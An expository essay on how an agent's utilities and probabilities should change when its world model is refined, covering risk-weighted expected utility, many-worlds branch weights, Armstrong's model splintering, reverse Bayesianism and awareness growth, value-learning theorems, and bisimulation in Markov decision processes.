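The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule for agents who dislike risk, called risk-weighted expected utility. Arrange an action's possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. The agent starts with the worst one and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(u ≥ uᵢ)) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2.

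If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that might not happen.

With this function, a coin flip that pays 4 or 8 is worth 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5. Now consider an even chance of getting either a sure 5 or that coin flip. In a coarse model both branches are worth 5, so the whole gamble is worth 5. A finer model lists the final payoffs as 4 with probability ¼, 5 with probability ½ and 8 with probability ¼. This gives

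4 + (¾)² × 1 + (¼)² × 3 = 4.75.

If the agent is offered a sure 4.9 instead, it refuses under the coarse model and accepts under the fine one. A coarse model can also undervalue a gamble. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) use a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, which is worth 5/9. If the agent first combines the two worst outcomes and gives them a single risk-weighted value of ¼, the gamble's value falls to 4/9.

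The main argument for Buchak's rule is that it permits a common pattern of choices called the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility rules out this combination, because both choices are about whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Risk-weighted utility allows it. If $0, $1 million and $5 million are worth 0, 1 and 2, the sure $1 million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.9901, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121.

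Thoma and Weisberg object that this calculation uses a small world, in which each prize is a final outcome. A person who wins a million dollars may still fall ill or lose it all, so even a sure million is a gamble. They replace each prize with a bell curve that has the same average utility and a standard deviation of 0.2. The "safe" option is now worth 0.887 and the riskier one 0.900, so the agent prefers the riskier one, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 and slightly increasing the agent's aversion to risk restores the usual pattern. But the smaller spread also implies a chance below one in 10²³ that life with the extra million turns out no better than the winner would have expected without it.

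Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, accepts that the rule applies only to final outcomes and sees this as a strength, because an agent that cares about risk needs to know where the risk lies. She proposes replacing the bell curves with lopsided ones, since a million dollars makes the worst outcomes much less likely. With a smaller gap in utility between the two prizes and a width of 0.17, the usual pattern returns. But 0.17 is the lopsided curve's scale parameter. The curve's standard deviation is about 0.106, very close to the 0.1 that Thoma and Weisberg consider implausible.

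Her other reply is more convincing. People who answer a thought experiment may treat the million as a final outcome, and in that simplified world their reasoning is consistent. This defends their reasoning, but it does little to help an agent that must act when its model may always be missing some risk.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak shows that a group of outcomes can have a stable substitute value if it is contiguous, meaning that no outcome outside the group falls between the group's worst and best. Her example, borrowed from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so the buyer can group outcomes by whether there is a curse, but not by whether there is a topping. In the coin-flip example, 5 falls between the flip's outcomes of 4 and 8, so they are not a contiguous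 group.

Even when a group of outcomes is contiguous, its value in isolation can be the wrong substitute for it. In Thoma and Weisberg's three-outcome gamble, the two worst outcomes are contiguous and have a value of ¼ in isolation, but the substitute that preserves the total of 5/9 is ⅜. Finding that substitute requires the probability of the outcome outside the group. An agent can't calculate it in advance for physical distinctions it hasn't yet discovered.

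Whether the sensitivity is a fault depends on the agent's values. If the agent cares about the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average, a hidden coin flip is relevant and should affect its choice. Partition invariance assumes that the values of the parts already include any concern about risk. Stefánsson and Richard Bradley show how to include such concern by extending Jeffrey's theory to facts about what could have happened. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than getting nothing when no sure million was available. If these count as separate outcomes, the Allais preferences are compatible with averaging, but the agent's values must then cover what could have happened as well as what does.

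### Counting branches in quantum mechanics

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, gives a real example of possibilities that don't come in a fixed number. It holds that every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Each branch has a weight, the squared size of its component in the quantum state. The weights add up to one and match the probabilities of ordinary quantum mechanics.

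Suppose an experiment has an "up" branch with weight ⅔ and a "down" branch with weight ⅓. A bet pays 6 if the result is up and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 3.5. An agent that uses the weights values the bet at 4 and takes it, while an agent that counts the two branches equally values it at 3 and refuses. If a finer description splits the down branch into ten according to where a stray photon went, the counting agent's value for the bet drops to 6/11. The branches have no natural count, because the count depends on how finely one describes the surroundings.

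The weights don't have this problem because the parts of a branch correspond to perpendicular components of the quantum state. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of these components add up to the squared length of the whole, so the weights of the up branch's parts total ⅔ however finely one divides it.

All the outcomes are real in this picture, so it is unclear why an agent should care about the weights or treat them as probabilities. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, argues in his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse* that rational agents must treat them as probabilities. Under one of his axioms, branching indifference, an agent doesn't care whether a branch divides if all the agent's future selves get the same reward as before.

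The simplest version of the argument applies branching indifference to the bet. Suppose a second measurement, which doesn't affect the reward, splits the up branch into two branches of weight ⅓ each. By branching indifference, the agent values the bet the same as before. It now faces three branches of equal weight and, by symmetry, has no reason to favour any of them. The bet pays 6 in two of the three, so it should be worth 4, as the weights imply. Wallace's full theorem uses further axioms to cover unequal weights in general.

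Branching indifference is a stronger requirement than Jeffrey's averaging. Averaging works with any probabilities, including equal ones for "up" and "down", as long as the agent divides them consistently when it splits a branch. Wallace's axioms also determine the probabilities. He defends branching indifference on practical grounds, arguing that branching happens constantly and beyond anyone's control, so an agent that cared about the number of branches could never act on that preference.

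Critics reply that this doesn't make such preferences irrational. Huw Price, in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2010), compares an agent's future selves to the members of a society. People can reasonably care about how benefits are distributed among citizens as well as about the total. Similarly, an agent might refuse a bet that leaves one future self in misery, however small that branch's weight. David Albert, in *Probability in the Everett Picture* (2010), imagines someone who cares more about branches in which he is fatter, because there is more of him there. The example is deliberately silly, but it is hard to say which principle of rationality this preference violates. Foad Dizadji-Bahmani, in *The Probability Problem in Everettian Quantum Mechanics Persists* (2015), defends branch counting itself as a rational policy.

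A branch counter could always count at one chosen level of description. This would give a definite answer, but the answer would depend on an arbitrary choice, and the chosen level might have no clear meaning in a better physics model. Additive weights avoid both problems, which is a good reason to prefer them in an agent whose physics model may change. But they do not resolve Price's objection, which, like Buchak's, comes from the view that the distribution of outcomes can matter in its own right.

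### Utility over events

An agent may not need a utility function over complete worlds if it can assign values to propositions of any size. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) criticises the common assumption that utility is a computable function of the universe's complete physical state. Under this assumption, an agent that values beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and it must replace that function whenever a new theory of physics replaces quarks with something else.

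Demski's alternative is the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, whose basic objects are events. "The room is warm" is an event, and so is "the room is warm and there is mould behind the wardrobe". A world would be an event specific enough to settle every question, but the framework doesn't require such events to exist, so every description may have room for more detail. Quarks are no more fundamental than tables, since the agent infers both from experience. The agent's actions are also events, so its model can include the agent itself.

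This suits refinement well because each old event corresponds to a set of fine states, so it is still an event in the new model and keeps its value, whereas the old "complete" worlds turn out to be incomplete. The agent can keep the value of 10 for the warm room before it has any opinion about mould. But if an old event has no counterpart in the new physics, as with bonds between atoms inside a star, the agent still has to work out how to translate it.

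Demski also argues that assigning values to events allows goals that no computable function of worlds can express. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program reading an infinite history without a push can't calculate its utility, because at every point a push could still come later. An agent that assigns values to events needs only the probability of a push and never has to evaluate a complete history. Suppose it starts with a ¾ chance of pushing the button eventually, with half of that chance on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 5 at the start, 2 after one day without a push and about −1.4 after two.

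That example depends on a convenient set of probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. This is easy to simulate day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pushed. A reviewer of Demski's post also objects that the framework only hints at a solution to the ontology problem. It doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or how the agent should revise their values as it learns. The criticism is fair. Demski hopes that a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty can supply rules for revising the values, but the post only sketches how.

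An agent can assign values to events in Savage's framework as well as in Jeffrey's. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) fixes an act within Savage's framework, so that each state also describes a consequence. The value of an event is then its conditional expected utility, as in Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey's approach has the advantage that an agent can start from the values of events, without first assigning a utility to every complete state.

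### The values of the parts

Averaging places only one constraint on the values of new parts. If a warm room is worth 10 and is dry three times out of four, then the values of "warm and dry" (d) and "warm and damp" (w) must satisfy

0.75d + 0.25w = 10.

The values 12 and 4 fit, but so do 10 and 10, which the pullback gives. So do 0 and 40, which would suit someone who wants damp rooms for growing orchids. All three pairs give the same answer for every choice the old model could describe, provided the proportion of damp rooms stays the same.

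They give different results for new options. Suppose a dehumidifier costs 1 unit of utility and guarantees that a warm room will be dry. Buying it raises the value of the room from 10 to 11 with values of 12 and 4, but lowers it to 9 with the pullback and to −1 for the orchid grower. The old model had no action that affected damp separately from warmth, so we can't tell from the agent's earlier choices which of these values it should adopt.

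## Giving values to distinctions the old model lacked

The same difficulty arises when a scientific concept splits in two, as "mass" did. In Newton's mechanics, an object's mass is the same for every observer, and multiplying it by velocity gives momentum. In special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass, m, is the same for every observer, while relativistic mass, m/√(1 − v²/c²), gives momentum when multiplied by velocity but increases with speed. A ball with a rest mass of 4 kilograms has a relativistic mass of 5 kilograms when it moves at 60% of the speed of light.

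In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact of the matter about which of these quantities Newton was talking about. In his view, Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both, so a Newtonian sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. Nothing in Newton's practice could have settled the question, because at 300 metres per second the two masses of a 1-kilogram object differ by half a billionth of a gram.

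Suppose an agent values mass at one unit per kilogram and can have either a 4.5-kilogram ball at rest or the 4-kilogram ball moving at 60% of the speed of light. The Newtonian agent takes the 4.5-kilogram ball. After it learns relativity, it should still do so if it values rest mass, but it should switch if it values relativistic mass, because the moving ball has a relativistic mass of 5 kilograms. Physicists today mostly use "mass" to mean rest mass, but that convention doesn't determine which quantity the agent cared about.

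### Splintering

Stuart Armstrong calls this splintering. In his formalism, a model has three parts, (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, such as the temperature of a room, each with a range of possible values. A feature may have no value (the temperature of a room that doesn't exist) or several (the frequency of white light). E is the set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q gives conditional probabilities. In a model of an ideal gas, for example, Q gives the temperature given the pressure, the volume and the amount of gas, but the model doesn't have to include a probability for each pressure.

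A new model (F\*, E\*, Q\*) refines the old one if some of its environments, E\*₀, map onto E. Call the map q. It must be surjective, and it lets the agent use the new model to answer old questions:

Q\*₀(A | B) = Q\*(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B)),

where q⁻¹(A) is the set of new environments that q sends into A. These answers must be at least as good as the old model's, by some mixture of accuracy and simplicity that Armstrong leaves open. The new model may also contain environments outside E\*₀ that have no old counterpart, such as the inside of a star.

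A refactoring of an old reward function R is a new reward function that matches the pullback of R wherever q applies. A natural refactoring is one that is also simple, though Armstrong again doesn't define simplicity precisely. The reward splinters if it has no unique natural refactoring. Mass fits this description. For slow objects, rest mass and relativistic mass both differ from Newtonian mass by less than a Newtonian could have measured. For fast objects, which the Newtonian model describes badly, the two diverge. Both are simple, so Newtonian mass has no unique natural refactoring.

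However, the definition covers only part of the problem. It lets the agent choose values only for situations the old model didn't cover, so valuing dry and damp rooms differently does not count as a refactoring if both were "warm" in the old model. The definition also relies heavily on the word "natural". A reward equal to rest mass up to a tenth of the speed of light and zero above it fits the old data as well as the other two, and only a judgement about simplicity excludes it.

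### Which changes of model are legitimate?

Armstrong later tried to describe legitimate changes of model in general, using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows, or morphisms, between them. His arrows are relations. A relation r links each old environment to the new environments that might correspond to it, and r(A) is the set of new environments linked to anything in A. The relation is a morphism if, for every set A of old environments and every set B of new ones,

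Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)),

or if neither side of the inequality has a defined value. The idea is that probability flows along the links, so the environments linked to A must hold at least as much probability as A does.

Suppose the old model gives "warm" a probability of 0.8 and "cold" 0.2, and the new one gives "warm and dry" 0.6, "warm and damp" 0.2 and "cold" 0.2. Linking "warm" to both kinds of warm room satisfies every inequality. If the new model instead gives the warm rooms a total of 0.9, the second inequality fails, since 0.9 is more than 0.8. Morphisms also compose. Given a morphism from model 0 to model 1 and another from model 1 to model 2, following their links in turn gives a morphism from model 0 to model 2.

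But the inequalities accept some uninformative relations and reject ordinary learning. A relation that links every old environment to every new one always passes, because the right-hand sides then equal 1, even though it carries no information about which environments correspond. Armstrong gives updating on evidence as an example of a morphism, with each surviving environment linked to itself. But an environment that the evidence rules out has no links, so the first inequality requires its old probability to be zero. An update therefore fails if it rules out anything the agent had considered possible.

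A category theorist who studied the formalism raised a related objection. A relation records only whether two environments are compatible, whereas the models assign probabilities. The critic suggested replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over both models' features, from which one could recover each model's own probabilities. This would record how much of "warm" goes to "damp", not just that some of it may. It still wouldn't cover changes in which the new model contradicts the old one. Armstrong had tried several looser conditions for such cases, but the critic concluded that nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms, without which there are no theorems about which changes are safe.

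### Extrapolating a concept

Armstrong uses the term concept extrapolation for the skill of extending a concept safely beyond the situations in which the agent learned it. If a system has seen only photographs of happy people smiling and unhappy people frowning, the concept it learns fits happiness and smiling equally well. The two differ when an actor smiles on cue without being happy. Armstrong argues that humans have this skill to some degree and that an aligned AI would need more of it, because training data never cover every case.

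One cautious policy is to keep every natural extension and act only on comparisons that come out the same under all of them. This applies Field's account of truth to values. The mass-loving agent can safely prefer a 4-kilogram ball at rest to a 3-kilogram ball at 60% of the speed of light, since the second ball has a rest mass of 3 kilograms and a relativistic mass of 3.75, both less than 4. When the extensions give different rankings, as with the 4.5-kilogram ball, the agent can ask its designers. The policy depends on having the right extensions on the list. A longer list is more likely to include the right one, but it also leaves fewer comparisons that come out the same under every extension.

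### Awareness growth and reverse Bayesianism

Decision theorists study a similar problem under the name of awareness growth, in which someone starts to consider possibilities that had not occurred to them. Most of their work concerns probabilities. In the usual Bayesian account of learning, an agent that learns E replaces P(B) with P(B | E), but this works only if the agent already had a probability for E. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for new possibilities, which they called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are possibilities that the agent had already considered, their relative probability should not change:

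P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B),

where P⁺ is the agent's probability after its awareness has grown.

The philosopher Richard Bradley, who adopted the rule, illustrates it with a weather forecast. Suppose cold, cloudy weather has a probability of 0.2, and the forecaster then thinks of humidity. The humid and dry versions must share the 0.2, because humidity refines an existing possibility. If the forecaster instead thinks of mist, which is incompatible with rain, snow, cloud and sunshine, the old possibilities must lose some probability to it. Suppose cold rain had 0.4 and cold snow 0.1. If mist is given a fifth of the total, these fall to 0.32 and 0.08, and cold rain is still four times as likely as cold snow.

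Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows that the rule fails when two old descriptions turn out not to be equivalent. In the paper's example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat. You hear singing from the shower and give probability 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "the singer is a tenant" also has probability 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay equally likely, so you must give probability zero to the singer being the other tenant, even though you now recognize the possibility.

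Her second case has the same form. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You assign probability 0.5 to each of "heads", "tails" and "lion". You then realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

| | The flat | The coin |
|---|---|---|
| Old possibilities, 0.5 each | landlord; Bob, a tenant | heads; tails, with a lion |
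| New possibility | another tenant | tails, with Stonehenge |
| Ratio that should stay the same | landlord to Bob | heads to tails |
| Ratio that should change | landlord to tenant | heads to lion |

In the flat, a second possible tenant makes it more likely that the singer is a tenant, but a second design doesn't make tails more likely, because the coin is still fair. The old probabilities are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give the right answer in both.

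Mahtani also tests a weaker rule from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, although they did not design it for cases like these. The rule preserves the ratio of A's probability to B's only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, either because it is incompatible with both or because assuming it leaves their ratio unchanged. Another tenant's singing is incompatible with both the landlord's and Bob's, so those two stay equally probable, while the probability of "a tenant" can rise. Each of the three people could now have a probability of one-third, which seems reasonable. But Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and a lion, so these must stay equal too. If Stonehenge gets one-third, heads also gets one-third, so the rule allows a fair coin to be treated as biased because of a picture on its other side.

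Mahtani argues that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose you run the kitchen tap, the shower goes cold, and the person singing in it shouts something that reveals a second tenant. If this were your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, you would be mildly surprised. If it were a small flat where you had often stayed with close friends who tell you everything, you would be astonished. The possibility hadn't crossed your mind in either case, so something else must explain the difference. If you had a hidden probability for the other tenant all along, ordinary Bayesian learning can explain both reactions. Mahtani admits that this leaves open what should happen when a possibility simply occurs to someone without any new evidence.

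The answer may work for people, but an agent whose world model is an explicit list of states has no hidden attitudes unless its designers supply them. The discovery of isotopes is like the coin example, since learning that carbon comes in three kinds is no reason to expect more carbon. This is obvious to a chemist, but it does not follow from the old probabilities.

### Three responses to the failure of the rule

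Steele and Stefánsson reach the most sceptical conclusion, that there is no general rule of conservative change for awareness growth. One of their cases is a pure refinement. You are going to the cinema and don't know whether the film will be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realise that the film, which will be in French or German, may use easy or difficult language. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. Suppose you had given each genre a probability of 0.5. If easy language has a probability of 0.8, and thrillers make up 70% of films in easy language and 20% of the others, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

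A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide this into two steps, where the agent first adds the distinction without changing any ratios and then learns something about it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps that the agent could learn from. In their view, awareness growth replaces the whole space of possibilities with a new one, which may change how old propositions relate to each other. In another of their examples, hearing of Einstein's special relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in old hypotheses about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

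*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) does divide the process in two, but in a different place. The agent first decides which propositions in its new state of awareness are the same as which old ones, and only then extends its probabilities. With this order, a reformulated reverse Bayesianism can handle Mahtani's cases. An agent could, for example, carry over "Bob" in the flat case and "tails" in the coin case. Roussos leaves the choice to the agent but makes what he calls a partial proposal, that the agent should disturb as little of its earlier reasoning as possible. Separating the two questions seems right, but the first is the problem of finding the map φ between models, now for propositions instead of states.

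De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the trouble comes from leaving out a catch-all, a proposition such as "something else". Someone guessing what is in a wrapped book might think of novels and poems but not short stories. They should divide the possibilities into "novel", "poems" and "other", so that discovering short stories splits "other" into "stories" and "something else still". All awareness growth is then refinement. Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all because it has no content of its own. De Canson replies that standard Bayesianism can't distinguish catch-alls from other propositions. Anyone who considers that it might rain must also consider that it might not, and "not rain" covers just as many unspecified possibilities.

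Catch-alls would settle both of Mahtani's cases. If the agent gives 0.45 to the landlord, 0.45 to Bob and 0.1 to "someone else", the other tenant's probability is part of the 0.1. If it gives 0.5 to heads, 0.45 to a lion and 0.05 to "tails with something else", the probability of Stonehenge is part of the 0.05, and heads stays at 0.5. But this works only if the agent put the catch-alls in the right places beforehand. De Canson sets aside what rules should govern the new probabilities, because she is concerned with how to represent awareness growth. An agent that has to make decisions would also need a utility for each catch-all, and it is hard to say what utility a physicist in 1850 should have given an unknown state of matter.

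### What happens to utilities

Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, allows both the states and the outcomes to change. He works with a collection of contexts, each with its own list of states, list of outcomes and preferences. His theorem gives six axioms, modelled on Savage's, which hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every context and follows three rules between contexts:

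- Outcomes that appear in both contexts keep their relative spacing. Their new utilities equal a times the old ones plus b, with a greater than zero.
- Events that appear in both contexts keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Some events, such as the results of coin tosses, have probabilities that never change. There must be enough of them to divide the possibilities into parts as improbable as one likes.

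The probabilities in each context are unique, and so are the utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Suppose a freezing room is worth −10, a cold one 0, a warm one 10 and a hot one 20, and the agent splits "warm" into "dry" and "damp". The gap between hot and cold must stay twice the gap between cold and freezing. But the theorem places no limit on the values of "dry" and "damp". Both could be worth 50, or both −50, even though a warm room was worth 10. Dietrich notes this and treats averaging over the parts as a separate, "classical" condition. He doubts that this condition is realistic, since an agent that evaluates "warm" by averaging over "dry" and "damp" seems to be using a distinction it hasn't made yet.

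Probabilities can change just as freely. Someone may think a war between two countries fairly likely, then split it into "the first attacks the second" and "the second attacks the first", find both implausible and conclude that war is unlikely. The second rule permits this because "war" is no longer on the list of states, so no event remains to compare. Dietrich's axioms require the agent to rank two acts the same way in any two contexts that contain both, but acts are defined on states, so changing the states replaces the old acts. The agent can therefore reverse its ranking of the same two physical actions when it describes them differently.

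The first rule does not guarantee path independence either. Suppose one context has outcomes a, b and d, worth 0, 1 and 2. A second has a, b and c, also worth 0, 1 and 2, and a third has a, c and d, worth 0, 2 and 3. Each pair of contexts shares only two outcomes and ranks them the same way, so the rule holds. But the value of c on the first context's scale depends on which context is used to convert it. Using the second context, c is worth 2. Using the third, utilities must be multiplied by ⅔ so that d is worth 2 again, which makes c worth 4/3. Dietrich concludes that revising utilities is sometimes unavoidable, because no choice of units will make all the contexts agree.

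### Expecting one's values to change

An agent might also accept constraints on how it expects its judgements to change. In a talk on his work with Steele, Stefánsson argues that rationality puts few constraints on how people respond when their awareness grows, but strictly limits how they can expect to respond. For example, if someone is sure that an hour's reflection will make them value a house more, they should value it more already.

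London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, turn this idea into a rule for values. In their framework, which extends Jeffrey's, an agent refines an act A by distinguishing two ways of doing it. It doesn't yet know what the distinction will be, but it has beliefs about how the result might look: the values u₁ and u₂ of the two versions, and the probability q that doing A would mean doing the first. The refinement reflection principle states that the present value of A must equal its expected value after refinement:

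U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

The term in brackets is Jeffrey's average over the parts, which has to match the old value only in expectation, not after every refinement. The principle treats probabilities the same way, which makes it looser than reverse Bayesianism. Refining an act may make it seem more or less likely than before, as long as the agent didn't expect the change in either direction.

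London and Mohseni prove that if the agent thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ, refining its best act before choosing has positive expected value. The core of the proof is short. Once the agent has separated the two versions, it can choose the better one, and the larger of two different numbers is always greater than any average that gives weight to both. Therefore

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂] = U₀(A).

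Their example is an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. Dividing it seems to make one person's gain the other's loss, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

The principle does not make any particular choice stable. Suppose heating a room is worth 10 and wearing a coat instead is worth 9, so the agent plans to heat the room. It then considers refining "heat the room" into heating with ventilation and heating with the windows shut, which it regards as equally likely ways of carrying out the plan. It expects one of two results, each with probability ½:

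| Result of refining | With ventilation | Windows shut | Average | Coat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 16 | 12 | 14 | 9 | heat and ventilate |
| Unfavourable | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 | wear a coat |

The two averages, 14 and 6, have a mean of 10, so the principle holds. Refining first is worth (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5, which is more than 10, consistent with the theorem. Yet the agent has an even chance of abandoning its plan. The change can be arbitrarily drastic. A 1% chance of discovering that every version of heating is worth −1,000 is consistent with a present value of 10 if the average in the other cases is about 20.2. Any single result is compatible with the principle, because other results the agent considered possible could balance it.

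The size of the gain depends on what the agent controls. If it can't choose whether the room is ventilated, it gets the average of 14 in the favourable case and still wears a coat in the unfavourable one, for an expected value of 11.5. If the averages had been 11 and 9.5 (with a present value of 10.25), the agent would heat the room either way and gain nothing by refining its model. Much of what a better physics model adds is outside the agent's control, such as the half-life of carbon-14, although the agent can choose to build with carbon-12.

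Refining also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each refinement carries the same penalty and the expected gains steadily shrink towards zero, the agent should keep refining until the next expected gain is smaller than the penalty. For example, if the expected gains are 2.5, 1, 0.4 and so on, and the penalty is 0.5 each time, the agent should refine twice and then act, for an expected net gain of 2.5.

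Refining the options can sometimes remove the need to choose between two values. London and Mohseni consider an agent torn between honesty and compassion, and prove that if it can't rule out finding a version of some act that does best on both values, it has a positive chance of finding one. The same method can help with a splintered concept. Suppose the mass-loving agent notices that it could set the heavier ball moving at 60% of the speed of light. The ball would then have a rest mass of 4.5 kilograms and a relativistic mass of about 5.6. Both are greater than the lighter ball's, so the agent doesn't need to know which kind of mass it valued.

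All of this assumes that the agent trusts its process for refining values. The theorem measures the gain by the new values, so an agent whose reflection tended to inflate the value of whatever it examined would also seem to benefit. The principle rules out expecting such inflation, but it can't reveal inflation that the agent failed to anticipate. One surprising revision is weak evidence of a fault, since the principle allows for surprises. If a hundred independent revisions nearly all raised the value of the act under examination, that would be much stronger evidence of bias in the agent's expectations or its refining process.

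## Merging states without changing the best action

An agent doesn't need to value a new distinction that doesn't affect what it should do. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, have worked out conditions for when this is the case, in order to shrink large models by treating many states as one. The same conditions apply to an agent that moves from the small model to the large one.

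The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a) for taking that action. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth γ times as much for each step of delay. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Under the best policy, the expected total of discounted rewards from s is its optimal value V(s), which satisfies

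V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

Q(s, a) is the optimal action value, and the best action in s is the one with the largest Q.

### Exact bisimulation

A bisimulation is a grouping of states in which any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions for every action a:

- They give the same reward, so R(s, a) = R(t, a).
- They have the same total probability of moving into each group C, so P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a).

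Suppose a machine holds a lump of carbon. The lump is either graphite or diamond, and it consists of either carbon-12 or carbon-13, which are both stable isotopes. The agent can press the lump or wait.

| State | Press | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite-12 | 25% diamond-12, 75% graphite-12; reward 0 | no change; reward 0 |
| Graphite-13 | 25% diamond-13, 75% graphite-13; reward 0 | no change; reward 0 |
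| Diamond-12 | shatters into graphite-12; reward 0 | no change; reward 1 |
| Diamond-13 | shatters into graphite-13; reward 0 | no change; reward 1 |

Graphite-12 never turns into diamond-13, so the two kinds of graphite have different transitions. But each has a 25% chance of becoming some kind of diamond, so "graphite" and "diamond" are valid groups.

States in the same group also have the same optimal value. One way to compute V is to start with 0 for every state and apply the formula above repeatedly. If the members of each group have equal values in one round, they also do in the next, because the formula then depends only on the rewards and the group totals. With γ = 0.8, both diamonds get 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and approach 5. Both graphites get 0, then 0.2, then 0.48, and approach 2.5. The action values also match within each group. For both graphites, pressing is worth 2.5 and waiting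 is worth 2. For both diamonds, pressing is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5. A two-state model without isotopes gives the same results.

A program can find the coarsest such grouping by putting all states in one group, separating those with different rewards, and then repeatedly splitting any group whose members have different chances of reaching the other groups. De Blanc's search for a map between ontologies uses a looser version of this idea, with sensor readings in place of rewards.

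Exact bisimulation is too strict for models based on measurement. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) illustrates this with four states and a single action. Only one state gives a reward. Two of the others are equivalent only if they lead to it with exactly the same probability, even if the reward is tiny. If the reward is zero, all four states are equivalent, so the right grouping depends on the rewards as well as the physics.

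### Weaker conditions and new rewards

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared five conditions for merging states, from bisimulation down to sharing a best action. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise which are safe for planning. The last column below adds whether each grouping stays safe under a new reward function that gives merged states the same rewards.

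| What merged states must share | Is the merged model's best policy optimal in the full model? | Is it still optimal after such a change of reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and group transitions (bisimulation) | yes | yes |
| Action values under every policy | yes | not always |
| Optimal action values | yes | not always |
| Best action and its value | yes | not always |
| Best action only | not always | not always |

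Merging states that share only a best action is unsafe because their values can differ. Suppose a robot at a fork can go to a rich mine, where digging gives a reward of 10, or a poor one, where digging gives 2. The road to the poor mine also gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, going to the rich mine is worth 8 and going to the poor one is worth 2.6. But "dig" is the best action in both mines, so the robot may merge them under this condition. If digging in the merged mine gives the average reward of 6, the road to the rich mine is worth 4.8 and the road to the poor mine is worth 5.8, so the robot goes to the poor mine.

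Walsh and colleagues give the example of a grid in which each state records two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, so a model that preserves every optimal action value must include the colour. A model that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the two coordinates. A model that preserves only the best action also drops one of the coordinates, and planning with it gives a worse policy.

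The weaker conditions can fail under new rewards because they don't constrain the transitions. Suppose machine A always makes a 1-kilogram diamond, while machine B makes a 2-kilogram diamond or nothing, with equal probability. At one unit of reward per kilogram, both machines have the same expected value. If running the machine is the only possible action, all four weaker conditions allow the agent to merge them. If a 2-kilogram diamond then becomes worth 5, B's expected value rises to 2.5 while A's stays at 1, but the merged model still assigns them the same value. Bisimulation would have kept them separate, because they have different chances of producing each size of diamond. Bisimulation does fail if the new reward distinguishes states within a group, for instance by giving extra reward for carbon-12.

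Walsh and colleagues propose a cautious way to reuse a grouping in new tasks. The agent solves many sample tasks and keeps every variable that matters in at least one of them. The guarantee requires a large sample, and an unusual new task may still need a variable the agent has dropped.

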